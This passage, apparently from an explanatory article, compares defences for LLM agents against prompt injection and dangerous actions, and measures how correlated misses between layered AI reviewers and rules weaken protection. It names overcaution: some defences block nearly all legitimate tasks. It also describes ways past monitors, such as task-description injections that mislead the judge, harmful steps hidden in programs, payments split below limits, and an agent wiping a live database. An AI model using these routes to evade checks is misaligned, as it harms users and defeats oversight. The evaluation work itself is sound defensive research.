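Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of a step that isn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Attacks that worked through the task description succeeded 14 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the rest. The judging model reads that description too, so the text that misled the agent may also have made the action look legitimate to the judge.

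With the language model switched off, AgentBouncer refused everything outside its list of safe operations. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8 percent of the bugs, mainly because it couldn't write to the repository. This boundary is stricter than most companies would use. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, allows writing inside the project folder. A sandbox set up for fixing bugs would surely have let the agent fix more of them, but Joos and Pradel's comparison doesn't include one.

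### When the defence stops the work

A fixed plan is easier to protect than one that changes. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way. Each task also contains at least one useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's prompt to log in first, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail.

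They tested ten defences in 560 attack cases. These are some of the results with GPT-4o, an older model:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text as untrusted) | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 (filters out suspected injections) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
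| ProtectAI (also a filter) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Progent (limits which tools the agent may use) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's zero scores largely result from the test's design. CaMeL fixes its program before reading anything, and every task here needs a change of plan. The agents were also told to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which is the usual remedy when a policy blocks a step. CaMeL does much better on AgentDojo, where far fewer tasks need a new plan. Real office work probably falls between the two benchmarks.

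Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, had the best balance between task completion and security. It completed 55 percent of tasks, and 9 percent of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, so their results on lost work are more useful than those on security.

DRIFT let through under 1 percent of attacks in AgentDyn and 84 percent in the AgentBouncer tests, so a company that knew only the first figure could badly overestimate its protection. Joos and Pradel had to adapt DRIFT to an agent that can run any command, which may explain part of the gap. The attacks also differed. AgentDyn's attacks hide instructions in text that the agent reads, which DRIFT was built to handle, while most of the AgentBouncer attacks hid the harmful behaviour inside a program.

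Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap within a single benchmark. They tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Two of the defences, Progent and Melon, stopped nearly every attempt to make the agent call the wrong tool. Both did little against attacks that changed the agent's reasoning or the details of a call, such as the account receiving a payment, because the agent still called a tool it was allowed to use.

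Shorter running times can also be misleading. Tasks took about 20 percent less time with Progent than with no defence because Progent ended many of them early. With Task Shield, which uses a second model to check each action against the user's goal, tasks took about three times as long as with no defence.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed benchmarks suggest. *The Same Zero* (2026) argues that two defences with identical attack success rates, even rates of zero, can offer different guarantees. A keyword filter that stops every attack in a test may miss a later one that is worded differently, while a list of permitted payees would still block payments to anyone not on it.

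### How much a second layer adds

Suppose one layer misses 17 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's automatic reviewer did on cases of overreach, and a second layer misses 10 percent. The 10 percent is a hypothetical figure. If the misses are independent, the second layer misses a tenth of what gets past the first:

0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017, or 1.7 percent

If the misses overlap completely, the first layer also misses everything that the second one misses, and 10 percent gets through. For cases in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

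share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent. With these miss rates, ρ can't exceed about 0.74, the value that gives the full 10 percent.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of 174 fixed rules and several AI reviewers on 560 actions that a system should block, and measured the overlap between these layers.

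| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI reviewer | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI reviewers | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one AI reviewer missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The typical correlation between two AI reviewers' misses was 0.43 under the stricter of Yang's two ways of counting them. With that correlation, 6.5 percent of dangerous actions in the example above would get through instead of 1.7 percent.

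The rules probably did better on this test than they would elsewhere, because their developers had tuned them on much of the test set. On a separate set of actions, mostly involving cloud systems and software infrastructure, the rules missed 53 percent. The experiment also didn't include an attacker trying to get past both layers at once.

Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three AI reviewers had all missed, whichever three were used. A company choosing a new control should therefore test it on the actions that its present controls let through, because the control's overall accuracy is a poor guide.

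The misses of two AI systems don't always overlap much more than chance would predict. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), two monitors for chat requests both missed 163 of 344 test requests, compared with 149 expected if their misses were independent. Another pair both missed 190, compared with 192 expected.

Some overlap arises because certain actions are hard for anyone to judge. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 percent of the overlap between AI reviewers to this, depending on the method. Other causes come from how a company builds its system:

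- A shared model can make the same mistake twice. In the main AgentBouncer tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the judge.
- Shared credentials can expose two layers at once. If an agent finds a key that can change both the firewall and the reviewer's settings, neither is much use.
- One administrator may wrongly mark a website as trusted in both the network allowlist and the reviewer's instructions.
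- One proxy can carry traffic for several barriers, which then fail together, as happened with the package service in OpenAI's tests.

A benchmark is unlikely to reveal the last three, because its designers set up the keys, settings and network correctly before testing starts. The layers could appear independent in thousands of tests and still fail together if somebody steals the key.

Adding a layer also adds false blocks, because a harmless action has to pass every check. If two layers each wrongly block 4 percent of harmless actions, together they block between 4 and 8 percent. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for chat models. The results for each safeguard alone suggested that all seven together would refuse 60 percent of harmless requests, but the full set refused 83 percent.

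### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all of these tests use planted attacks. Chu found that published defences concentrate on attacks that researchers have already studied well, and benchmarks have much the same bias. They give little idea of how often a defence would catch an honest error.

AgentBouncer would stop some errors, because it can block the deletion of a system file whatever the reason for the request. It would be less effective in the Prisma case, in which an agent wiped a live database by giving the wrong address. For connections other than ordinary web traffic, AgentBouncer's judge receives the destination but not the contents, so this one would probably have looked like a permitted tool connecting to a database the agent was allowed to use.

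None of the experiments includes the five $1,000 payments or anything like them. AgentBouncer checks each request separately and reuses its earlier approvals, so it has no running total to compare against a limit. A benchmark for composite violations would need company rules about totals and combinations, along with legitimate tasks that come close to the limits.

The experiments also leave out human approval. For AgentSpec, Joos and Pradel replaced the option of asking a person with an automatic refusal. Yang had no data on what people do with the actions that a reviewer passes to them, so he had to count them all as either stopped or missed. Switching between the two reversed five of the study's conclusions. Which count is closer to the truth depends on how many requests the person reads each day.

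The experiments also don't compare the products that companies use to set a perimeter, such as device policies, approved-agent lists and commercial network filters, with runtime checks on the same attacks. Such a test would be harder to run because researchers would have to measure how much work employees could no longer give to a banned agent, and how much they moved to a computer outside the policy.

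Researchers test defences that are switched on and working, but Yang's study included a control fault by accident. Yang had requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the reviewers, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call.
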